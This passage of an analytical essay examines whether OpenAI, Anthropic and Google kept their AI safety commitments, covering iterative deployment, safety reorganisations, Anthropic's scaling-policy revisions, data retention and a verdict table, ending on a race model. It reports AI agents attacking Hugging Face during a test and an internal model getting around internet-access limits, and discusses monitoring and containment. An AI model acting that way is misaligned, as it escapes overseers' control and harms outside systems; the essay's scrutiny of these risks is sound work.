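Training such models is expensive, so the lab needs revenue or investors who expect it. Anthropic also saw some overlap between safety and sales. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones rated highly, which makes it better behaved and easier to sell.

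Anthropic admitted that this strategy involved "a difficult trade-off". Its research might speed up a dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It could cite its handling of the first version of Claude as one example of restraint. It trained the model in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released Claude only when the gap between the model and publicly available systems had narrowed. It also said that if AI safety began to look unachievable, its role would be to sound the alarm, and perhaps to join an effort to halt AI progress.

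The essay did not persuade Matuschak. In his published notes on it, *Anthropic*, he objected that Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all face strong pressure to accelerate, or explained how its actions would affect other labs. He is a little too harsh, since Anthropic did warn that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. But he was right to ask why Anthropic would behave differently in such a race. Three years later, Shaya Zarkesh described much the same pressure from the inside.

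Needing access to frontier models also doesn't by itself justify leading the industry. Researchers can learn a good deal from a model six months behind the best one, or from a competitor's model if the competitor gives them access. Anthropic answers that research alone isn't enough, because somebody also has to know how to build the latest findings into real systems quickly. That is a good reason for a safety-minded company to have a product, but it doesn't establish how close to the frontier the company must be.

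Dario Amodei has since conceded much of Matuschak's point about incentives. In his January 2026 essay, which Lockwood quotes, he wrote that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the danger that models act against people's wishes. He added that he believed "the only solution is legislation". The Decoder reported that Anthropic later called for binding audits of frontier models.

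This is a serious answer, because such a law would restrain Anthropic too. But governments would have to pass it, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If he is right about their speed, Anthropic will have to resist the race for some time without the law he considers necessary.

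### Finding faults through release

OpenAI defends iterative deployment by pointing to the limits of testing. "We know we can't imagine every possible future scenario," Altman and Brockman wrote in 2024, so the company needed "a very tight feedback loop".

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. Testers who try 10,000 conversations have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the company releases the chatbot and users have ten million conversations with it, about ten will contain such an answer. Engineers can then look for what those conversations had in common and retrain the model. If each bad answer does little harm and the company is watching closely, it learns about a fault that no practical test would have revealed. A company that worked in secret for years might first discover the same fault in a far more powerful system.

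According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Altman and OpenAI decided that the best way to a safe future was to give many people access to AI, so that they could get used to it and expose its flaws quickly. Altman and Brockman cited GPT-4 as an example, saying that their teams used what they learned after its release to improve the model's behaviour and the monitoring of abuse. Anthropic takes a similar view of its research, and said in 2023 that methods for finding safety problems would probably need repeated trial and improvement.

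David Robinson accepts that trial and error worked for chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. He imagined rogue agents that hold hospital computers for ransom and never need to sleep. If an agent did that once in a million uses, ten million uses would produce about ten cases, and a hospital could not accept even the first as part of learning by trial and error.

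The incidents of 2026 expose another weakness in OpenAI's defence. Its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a gradual release to customers could not have limited the damage. Two years earlier, Altman and Brockman had listed "thoughtfulness around what they're connected to as they train" among the work needed for AI systems that act on people's behalf. ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that in another recent incident, an internal OpenAI model got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of danger and still failed to prevent it, which supports Robinson's demand for several independent layers of protection.

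Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was making sure its models did not outgrow its ability to manage and secure them, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he also promised better security in research and testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. Mint reports that OpenAI wants the monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

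These measures answer part of Robinson's objection. Secure testing environments would address the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days before his essay appeared. But the company can hold back a model only if it recognises in time that the model is too capable for its safeguards, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that it can misjudge this. Better monitoring may help it notice sooner, but Robinson also wanted reasons to trust a model when nobody is watching, and Pusateri did not claim to have them.

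### Spreading safety work through the company

OpenAI said in May 2024 that it was redistributing the Superalignment team's work across the company, Axios reported. In July 2026, when its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, it defended a similar change that put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes the chief research officer, Mark Chen, as wanting safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

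There is a good argument for having safety researchers work alongside developers instead of in a separate team. A separate team may see a model late, after developers have spent months on it and managers have chosen a launch date. If the team then discovers that the model deceives its users, everyone has a reason to hope the problem is minor. A safety researcher who works with the developers might catch the problem while they are still choosing the training data, when it is easier to fix. Other staff may also take safety more seriously if they can't leave it to specialists.

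However, that safety researcher loses some independence, because it is harder to demand a delay from an executive who is responsible for the next model and also decides your promotion. Research and safety both report to Glaese, so she will have to settle many of the conflicts between them herself. She may settle them well, but fewer people outside her teams will know about them.

It can also become hard to tell who is doing the work. A former employee told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that safety procedures were so siloed that even staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. This is one anonymous account, but if OpenAI had really spread safety work through the company, its employees should have found it easier to learn this.

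A company can reassign a research programme and still lose much of it if the people who know how to do the work leave. Fortune listed eight more researchers who left OpenAI after Leike and Ilya Sutskever in 2024, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

OpenAI has partly answered the question of who is responsible for safety. Its spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal was running its safety governance, including decisions about which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's updated framework did not name the other members of her committee. Engadget noted in July 2026 that the company still had a head of preparedness. Naming a person helps outsiders somewhat, but they would learn more from the number of staff and the amount of computing power assigned to safety work before and after each reorganisation.

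OpenAI's defence is least convincing when nobody with the relevant expertise remains. When its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, the company said that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams dealt with it. But Female Invest's *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* cites a person familiar with her role, who said she had been the only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement. Other teams can apply ethical advice, but they may lack the time and training to give it.

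### Changing promises, and stopping alone

Companies have a fair case for revising their safety commitments, because people who write rules for a future technology have to guess. They may require a test that measures the wrong thing, or spend heavily on a danger that never appears while neglecting one nobody expected. In 2023, Anthropic wrote of its research that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and said it had little attachment to any particular plan. A safety rule should be harder to change than a research plan, but being unable to correct a bad rule would not make a company safer.

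Competitors are a further problem for a promise to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. ynet reports a similar warning from US and Israeli officials, who worry about what authoritarian governments would do with a lead in cyberwarfare. If they are right, a careful lab would not make the world safer by stopping alone.

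Many of the labs' leaders have asked for a way to slow down together. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 staff letter asking for the US government's help with tools for slowing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that the signatories wanted the option to buy time to deal with new risks, and warned of the competitive pressure on any company that acts alone.

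A critic can accept all this and still object to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Anthropic already knew about competition in 2023, when it warned of competitive races in the same essay that announced its plan to build models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive. Anthropic could reply that it had expected other labs or governments to follow its example. Their failure to do so would be new information, but it would also mean that leading by example had not worked.

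Competition may explain why a lab won't halt for a year by itself, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left Leike's team short of computing power or let agents reach outside systems during a test. A lab can fix such problems without falling behind. Every lab, including the least careful, can also claim that its rivals are less careful.

Jacob Coxon rejected the argument that somebody worse would build the technology anyway. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he argued that people who join the race need extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had concluded that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

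Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about Coxon, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), though it had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The closest thing to an answer from the company was a personal post by Evan Hubinger, who believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it was not clearly on track to solve the alignment of superintelligence. He defended his colleagues' effort, which Coxon had not really attacked, more than their decision to stay in the AI race.

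Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Zarkesh. His letter is harder to answer with a statement because he doubts the company's ability to judge its own motives, and any assurance from its leaders would raise the same doubt. They could answer him better by accepting a limit they can't remove on their own. Their support for binding audits is a step toward that.

### Sceptics outside the labs

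Some outsiders think both the labs and their former employees exaggerate the danger. In 2024, Axios described sceptics who doubted that ever larger generative models would lead to AGI. Others argued that doomsday scenarios flatter AI researchers and distract from discrimination, scams and lost jobs. The doubt about progress was easier to hold before September 2026, when OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, according to *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026). However, a system can excel at mathematics without matching people at everything else.

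Another group calls estimates of extinction risk such as Hubinger's unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them, Financial Express reported. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, has also given such an estimate, putting the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent.

They are right that waiting to see what happens won't settle the matter, since nobody would be left to record an extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence that the risk was low. If one person gives extinction within ten years a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent, ten safe years would favour the optimist by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because survival has a probability of 90 percent on the first view and 99 percent on the second.

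But the same objection applies to anyone who says the risk is negligible. Researchers can still test some of the claims behind an estimate, such as whether models deceive their testers or break out of a closed environment. The results of those tests are a better basis for a safety rule than anyone's estimate of the risk.

Nvidia, the chipmaker, objects to slowing down for a different reason. It argues that engineering can solve the problem of rogue agents, ynet reports, and it has launched a security platform that uses hardware and networking chips to confine them. So Nvidia accepts that agents may try to escape, but thinks developers can contain them without slowing down. It has a commercial interest in this position, since it sells chips to the labs and now sells the barriers too. Hardware barriers may be harder for an AI agent to tamper with than software ones, but they offer less protection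 once a customer has given the agent access to email, bank accounts or a company's network.

After Coxon resigned, the investor and researcher Azeem Azhar suggested a way to check whether Anthropic meant what its staff said. In a post that Deutscher quotes, he wrote that if the company was intellectually honest, the danger would have to appear in the documents for its share sale. When the prospectus came out, the blogger thezvi found only a brief mention of the risk to human survival, which gave both believers and sceptics some support.

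Amodei has tried to avoid the most alarming language. He dislikes "doomerism", which he said often sounded like religion or science fiction, but he also wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His view is much closer to Coxon's than to that of people who dismiss the danger. His own argument depends on the danger being real, because if advanced AI poses little threat, it matters much less whether a careful company builds it first. Even if the threat were small, OpenAI would still owe an explanation for the computing power it promised Leike's team.

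## Which safety commitments were kept

A company keeps a commitment if it does what the wording requires, and breaks it if it acts against that wording while it is still in force. If the company announces a change before acting against the old wording, people who relied on the promise may lose just as much as they would from a breach, but they at least know about the change.

Many promises are hard to judge because outsiders can't see the relevant facts. Anyone can check whether a safety report appeared on the day a model went on sale, but only the company knows how many chips a research team used last year. A relatively open company can also look worse than a secretive one because it publishes more. Anthropic publishes a dated log of changes to its safety policy, so critics can easily list its retreats. They have much less to check when a lab makes only a few vague promises.

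### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the post that announced the team, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI much smarter than people. "Compute" means computing power.

OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the commitment did not grow as the company bought more chips. People often remember it as a larger promise, and Transformer described it as 20 percent of the company's total compute. OpenAI also promised the computing power to a research problem rather than to one team. It called the Superalignment team its chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

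Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million hours of chip time by July 2023. It would have to give alignment research 20 million hours, or 5 million a year if it spread them evenly over four years. If the company was using 500 million hours a year by the fourth year, alignment research would get 1 percent of that year's total and OpenAI would still be keeping its promise.

About half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune that the company broke its promise to give the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023. They said the team never received anything close to that amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got its chips through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger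 one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment.

One source told Kahn that nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

This ambiguity gives OpenAI a possible defence. If the 20 percent was to be spread evenly over four years, OpenAI would have owed the team only a little over 4 percent by the time it closed the team in May 2024. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it has until July 2027. The company has also bought so many chips since 2023 that its remaining alignment researchers may already have used more compute than a fifth of what it had when it made the pledge.

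But this defence fits the pledge's wording and not its obvious meaning. OpenAI made the pledge in a post asking researchers to work on the problem, then repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and closed the team after ten months. Leike's public complaint about the shortage supports the anonymous accounts, although he and the other sources had reason to resent the company's decisions. One source, unlike the rest, said the team had lacked compute from the start and not just since the board crisis of November 2023, which would mean that the crisis can't explain the shortage.

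OpenAI appears to have broken the pledge in substance, but outsiders cannot verify whether it strictly complied. OpenAI could settle that question by publishing how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and how much alignment research has used each year since.

### Testing time and safety reports

At an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, OpenAI promised to test frontier models before release and publish the results at launch, according to Obsolete. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that it was not very fair to describe testing as reduced.

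The promise, as Obsolete describes it, sets no minimum testing time, so shorter testing does not necessarily break it. Software can run thousands of test questions on a model at once, and a model that is very similar to the previous one may need fewer new tests. Other work is harder to speed up, because a biologist may need days to find a way to get a model to give dangerous instructions, and engineers then need time to fix the weakness before she tries again.

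To judge whether OpenAI kept this promise, an outsider would need to know which tests it dropped and whether the testers had the version that customers later received. Outsiders can't learn either from the number of days spent testing alone, so they can't verify the promise.

The date a company published its results is easier to check. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its safety report. OpenAI called the product a frontier model in that report, so by its own description it had broken its promise to publish safety reports for frontier models at launch. The delay matters because customers were already using the tool when the report came out.

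OpenAI published no safety report with GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and told TechCrunch that none was due because this was not a frontier model. OpenAI itself decided what counted as "frontier", and it had advertised significant improvements over its main model in coding and following instructions. An exemption may be reasonable for a model that adds little to the abilities of one the company has already tested, but unless someone else can apply the definition, OpenAI can avoid publishing a report by deciding that a model is not frontier.

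Google was also late to publish a safety report. Obsolete reported that in mid-April 2025 the company had still not released one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model on the market. By then, publishing such a report at launch was common practice in the industry. Critics can reasonably call the delay a breach, although a common practice is looser than a written promise with a date.

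OpenAI also changed what it promised to test. Its first Preparedness Framework included tests on models it had fine-tuned, or trained further, to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. An ordinary model may fail a biology test because it lacks training in such tasks or refuses to answer. Testing a fine-tuned version better shows what a determined group could do with the model if it stole a copy and trained it further.

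OpenAI dropped this promise in its April 2025 framework. Steven Adler, its former safety researcher, said he was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI did not strictly hide the change, since anyone could read the new framework. But if Adler is right, the revision was not open either, because readers had to compare the old and new documents to discover that OpenAI had removed a test.

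### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic made its best-known commitment, writing that its safety system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

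The policy linked models' abilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. If tests showed a model was close to a dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards ready before it went further. Keeping the promise would mean stopping whenever the safeguards were late, even if competitors carried on.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that the promise was never quite that firm. They point to an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic needed only to find that another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised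 to press the US government to act.

Anthropic removed the general commitment on 24 February 2026. It explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

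The new policy contains narrower promises about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
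- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires Anthropic to stop during a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Critics worry most about this situation, and it is also the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough.

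Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but came to think it was better, on balance, than the alternatives. They argue that Anthropic could otherwise have kept its commitment and fallen behind, or used the escape clause when the time came. Planning to use the clause would have given it a reason to claim that its model added little to the danger, even when that wasn't true. They preferred that the company admit its limits and publish more about the risks.

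Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it estimates the danger from its models, including some that only its own staff can use, and explains why it is going ahead. If an important part of the explanation is that competitors' models already create much of the same danger, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier lab explains such decisions in a structured way.

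Reporting is still a weaker commitment than a pause, because under the new policy Anthropic could publish its view that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and release its model the same day. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress. They suggested that it could have promised minimum staffing for those goals regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic therefore had options besides keeping a pause commitment it did not expect to honour or replacing it with better reporting.

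The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the rewrite a broken commitment, and that some now think no lab's safety promises are worth much. Their anger is understandable, since an employee who joined because of the pause promise can't take back the years she worked there. Williams and Freund say that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

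Even so, "revised openly" describes the change better than "broken", because Anthropic published the new wording with its reasons. None of these critics identifies a model that the company trained or released in breach of the old pause rule. But the change also shows that the company can withdraw its next promise in the same way.

Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause when it thinks it should. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the promises about competitors do not cover. The delay to its next large training run, which Zarkesh praised, suggests that it means this. But this is a statement of intent, and nobody could prove that Anthropic had failed to strongly consider a pause.

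### Moving the danger thresholds

A company can keep the same safeguards on paper but change the threshold for applying them. Anthropic's threshold for AI that does AI research has changed several times.

Under Anthropic's older policy, a model would cross a threshold when it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case", an argument that identified how the model might pursue goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced the danger. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was still below the threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

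Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic replaced that threshold with another, reached when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Williams and Freund identify this as the company's earlier definition of a higher threshold. Anthropic also dropped the duty to write an affirmative case, though it recommends that all developers make a strong argument for safety at the new threshold.

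One innocent explanation is that tests for "an entry-level researcher" may have stopped being useful, and a company that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold needs a better one. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for the danger that a model might secretly sabotage the training or testing of its successors. But these events closely fit an incentive that Williams and Freund describe in the old policy. Crossing a threshold meant expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to announce that it had crossed one.

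The company has since made the definition more exact. In April 2026 it said that the overall rate of progress in AI abilities would have to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, new ideas might become so hard to find that human researchers alone would progress at half the old speed. If AI tools restored the old speed, half the progress would depend on AI, but the threshold would not be crossed.

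Anthropic reasoned that steady progress gives less cause to expect a sudden acceleration. That makes sense if acceleration is the main worry, but it is less reassuring if the worry is that people are losing track of research done largely by machines. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must have an outside organisation review its Risk Report if the public version leaves out important information. A higher threshold can postpone that compulsory review, although since April 2026 the trust has been able to ask for one earlier.

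Anthropic also narrowed its security promise. In May 2025 it exempted its current security standard from having to stop any sophisticated insider, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. Previously it had made this exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The company argued that a group seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to trick a model into answering than to steal it through one of the few employees who could take it.

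In version 3.0, Anthropic also stopped promising to reach, on its own, the level of security needed to resist theft by a hostile state. It now recommends that level for the whole industry. Anthropic recorded all these changes publicly, so they count as open revisions. Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered the safeguards already in place, but it had weakened its promises about the future, when its models will presumably be more valuable to thieves.

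### Zero data retention

Zarkesh gave the "reversal of the decision to drop ZDR" as an example of Anthropic weakening its safety policies under competitive pressure. ZDR, or zero data retention, is an arrangement for business customers in which Anthropic keeps no records. Anthropic first stopped offering it for its most capable models, on safety grounds, and then restored it for some customers.

Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), Anthropic began on 9 June to keep prompts and answers from those models for 30 days. It gave the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A filter that examines each request separately and then discards it may never detect the pattern. Anthropic said its staff could not read the stored conversations by default, but that a small group of approved reviewers could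 examine flagged ones.

Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company had written that the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, hospitals and law firms found it hard to use the models with sensitive data, and that Microsoft restricted their use by its own staff.

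In August, OpenAI began testing a rival system that would look for misuse across related conversations without showing the company what customers had written (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic changed course about two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement for the 30-day data retention requirement and said that until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. The headline on Willing's article, that Anthropic was dropping the requirement, slightly overstates the change, because customers who were not eligible still had to accept the 30-day retention.

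The primary documents confirm that Zarkesh was right about the direction, but they also support a stronger criticism than his. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data immediately. It added that some misuse involved login details stolen from business customers, and that such misuse is hard to detect without monitoring over time. By its own reasoning, Anthropic had accepted weaker detection among some of the customers whose accounts thieves might use.

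The replacement restores much of what the company had given up. Anthropic planned to begin releasing it on 23 November, three days before Zarkesh published his letter. Customers must again keep 30 days of records, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for signs of a sophisticated attack and alerts both Anthropic and the customer if it finds any. Metz reported that the customer can then look at the conversation and decide what to do, but Anthropic can't see it.

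The new system should work well when a thief is using an honest company's account, because the company will want to stop him. It is weaker when the customer misuses the model, because Anthropic's staff would have an alert but no transcript. Anthropic made the change openly, announcing each step. The most doubtful part was the period in the autumn when some customers had neither the old records nor the new system.

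### Lapses Anthropic reported and promises it kept

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four ways it had not met the full letter of its rules. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It also changed some tests of a model's ability to act alone without updating the policy, although it said the wording was ambiguous about whether an update was required.

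The other two lapses concerned the quality of the tests. Anthropic had left out some basic methods for getting a model to do its best, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking it to write out its reasoning. Without them, a test can underestimate how dangerous a model is. Anthropic also had not designed its tests in one field to show that a model would stay below the danger threshold after a sixfold increase in scale.

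These are breaches, though small ones if Anthropic is right that they created minimal risk. Outsiders could hardly have discovered a missing test method without the company's help, so Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it. But part of its remedy was to relax the rules by extending the testing interval to six months and dropping the fixed sixfold margin. It said that the shorter deadline had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes show that a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by loosening them.

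Anthropic has kept some promises in full. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published a report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that its policy did not require an affirmative case for that model. Anyone can confirm that the report exists, but judging whether its conclusions are right would require access to the model and the tests.

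Anthropic also says it has met two goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety work that it describes as ambitious but not binding. One was to launch unusually ambitious security research, and Anthropic counted it as complete once it had chosen two projects and begun work on them. The other was to write an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards, which it sent to its leaders on 29 March. The company introduced the 30-day rule less than three months later and relaxed it in September.

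The verdicts below apply to the wording of each promise and to what outsiders can establish.

| Company | Commitment | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Give alignment research 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, over four years | It refused its main alignment team's requests and closed the team after ten months, according to people familiar with it | Broken in substance; strict compliance unverifiable |
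| OpenAI | Test frontier models before release | It reportedly cut testing from months to days | Unverifiable |
| OpenAI | Publish test results at launch | The Deep Research report came weeks late | Broken |
| OpenAI | Publish test results at launch | It issued no report with GPT-4.1, saying the model was not "frontier" | Unverifiable without an independent definition |
| OpenAI | Test versions fine-tuned for risky fields | It dropped the promise in April 2025 | Revised, but quietly |
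| Google | Publish a safety report at launch, as was common practice | It had not yet published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April 2025 | Arguably broken |
| Anthropic | Pause if its safeguards fall behind | It replaced the promise with narrower ones in February 2026 | Revised openly |
| Anthropic | Write an affirmative case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | It removed the threshold and the duty in February 2026 | Revised openly |
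| Anthropic | Protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders | It narrowed the standard in May 2025 | Revised openly |
| Anthropic | Keep records from its most capable models for 30 days | It exempted some customers in September 2026, then moved storage to customers' own accounts | Revised openly |
| Anthropic | Follow the testing rules in its 2023 policy | It reported four shortfalls | Broken in minor ways, and disclosed |
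| Anthropic | Publish sabotage reports for more capable models | It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 | Kept |
| Anthropic | Start ambitious security research and report on data retention | It announced that it had done both by April 2026 | Kept, by its own account |

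## Whether profit explains the lapses

OpenAI and Anthropic have broken or weakened several safety promises while earning billions of dollars, but that does not prove they did it for the money. Managers at a charity also miss deadlines, and a researcher who doesn't care about revenue may still hurry because she worries about who will finish first. The remedy depends on the cause. An agreement between labs would help if they rush because they fear each other, but not if their engineers set up tests carelessly.

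### Four explanations

All four explanations in the table could lead to a hurried launch, so the launch alone can't tell an outsider which one is right.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Safety work loses out when it delays something the company can sell. Caution is cheap, or comes when customers and investors want reassurance. |
| Fear of a rival | The lab hurries most when a competitor is close, even on models it does not plan to sell. It slows down if competitors credibly agree to do the same. |
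| Honest disagreement about risk | Executives skip a precaution because they think it unnecessary. They held that view before it became convenient, and they change course when new evidence appears. |
| Haste and poor organisation | Things go wrong even when nobody gains. Staff misconfigure systems or don't know who is responsible, and a modest amount of time and money fixes the fault. |

A desire for revenue or fear of a rival explains OpenAI's repeated refusals to give its alignment team more chips better than poor organisation does, because managers received the requests and turned them down. OpenAI's late safety report on Deep Research could have resulted from commercial pressure or carelessness.

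The desire for revenue and the fear of rivals are especially hard to separate at a company whose business depends on staying ahead. After reading Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi concluded that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An executive with that plan has both a commercial and a strategic reason to hurry, and may not know which one motivated her.

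Critics usually give too little attention to honest disagreement as a possible explanation for the lapses. Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants to pause research as soon as possible while negotiating with China. Both think AI could be extremely dangerous. If Amodei is sincere, he isn't trading safety for profit when he trains the next model, even though Lifland would consider that decision reckless.

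But money can influence a sincere belief. Executives who thought the danger unmanageable would probably have left, so those who remain tend to hold beliefs that let the company carry on. Nolan reports that executives at both labs deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability, since more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although their failures can be more severe. That may be true, but it also suits the labs' commercial interests. Disagreement about risk explains declining to make a promise better than it explains making one and then breaking it, because executives who had changed their minds could have said so.

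### A race without money

Suppose two labs are trying to build the first very powerful AI, and neither cares about money or fame. Each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, they have an equal chance of finishing first, and if only one rushes, it always finishes first. A lab's AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the lab is careful and a 30 percent chance if it rushes.

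Each lab scores outcomes by how good they are for humanity. A catastrophe scores 0. The lab trusts itself to use a successful AI well, so it scores its own success at 100. It has a low opinion of its rival's judgement, so it scores the rival's success at 40. The table gives the average score a lab can expect.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 63 | 28 |
| Lab rushes | 70 | 49 |

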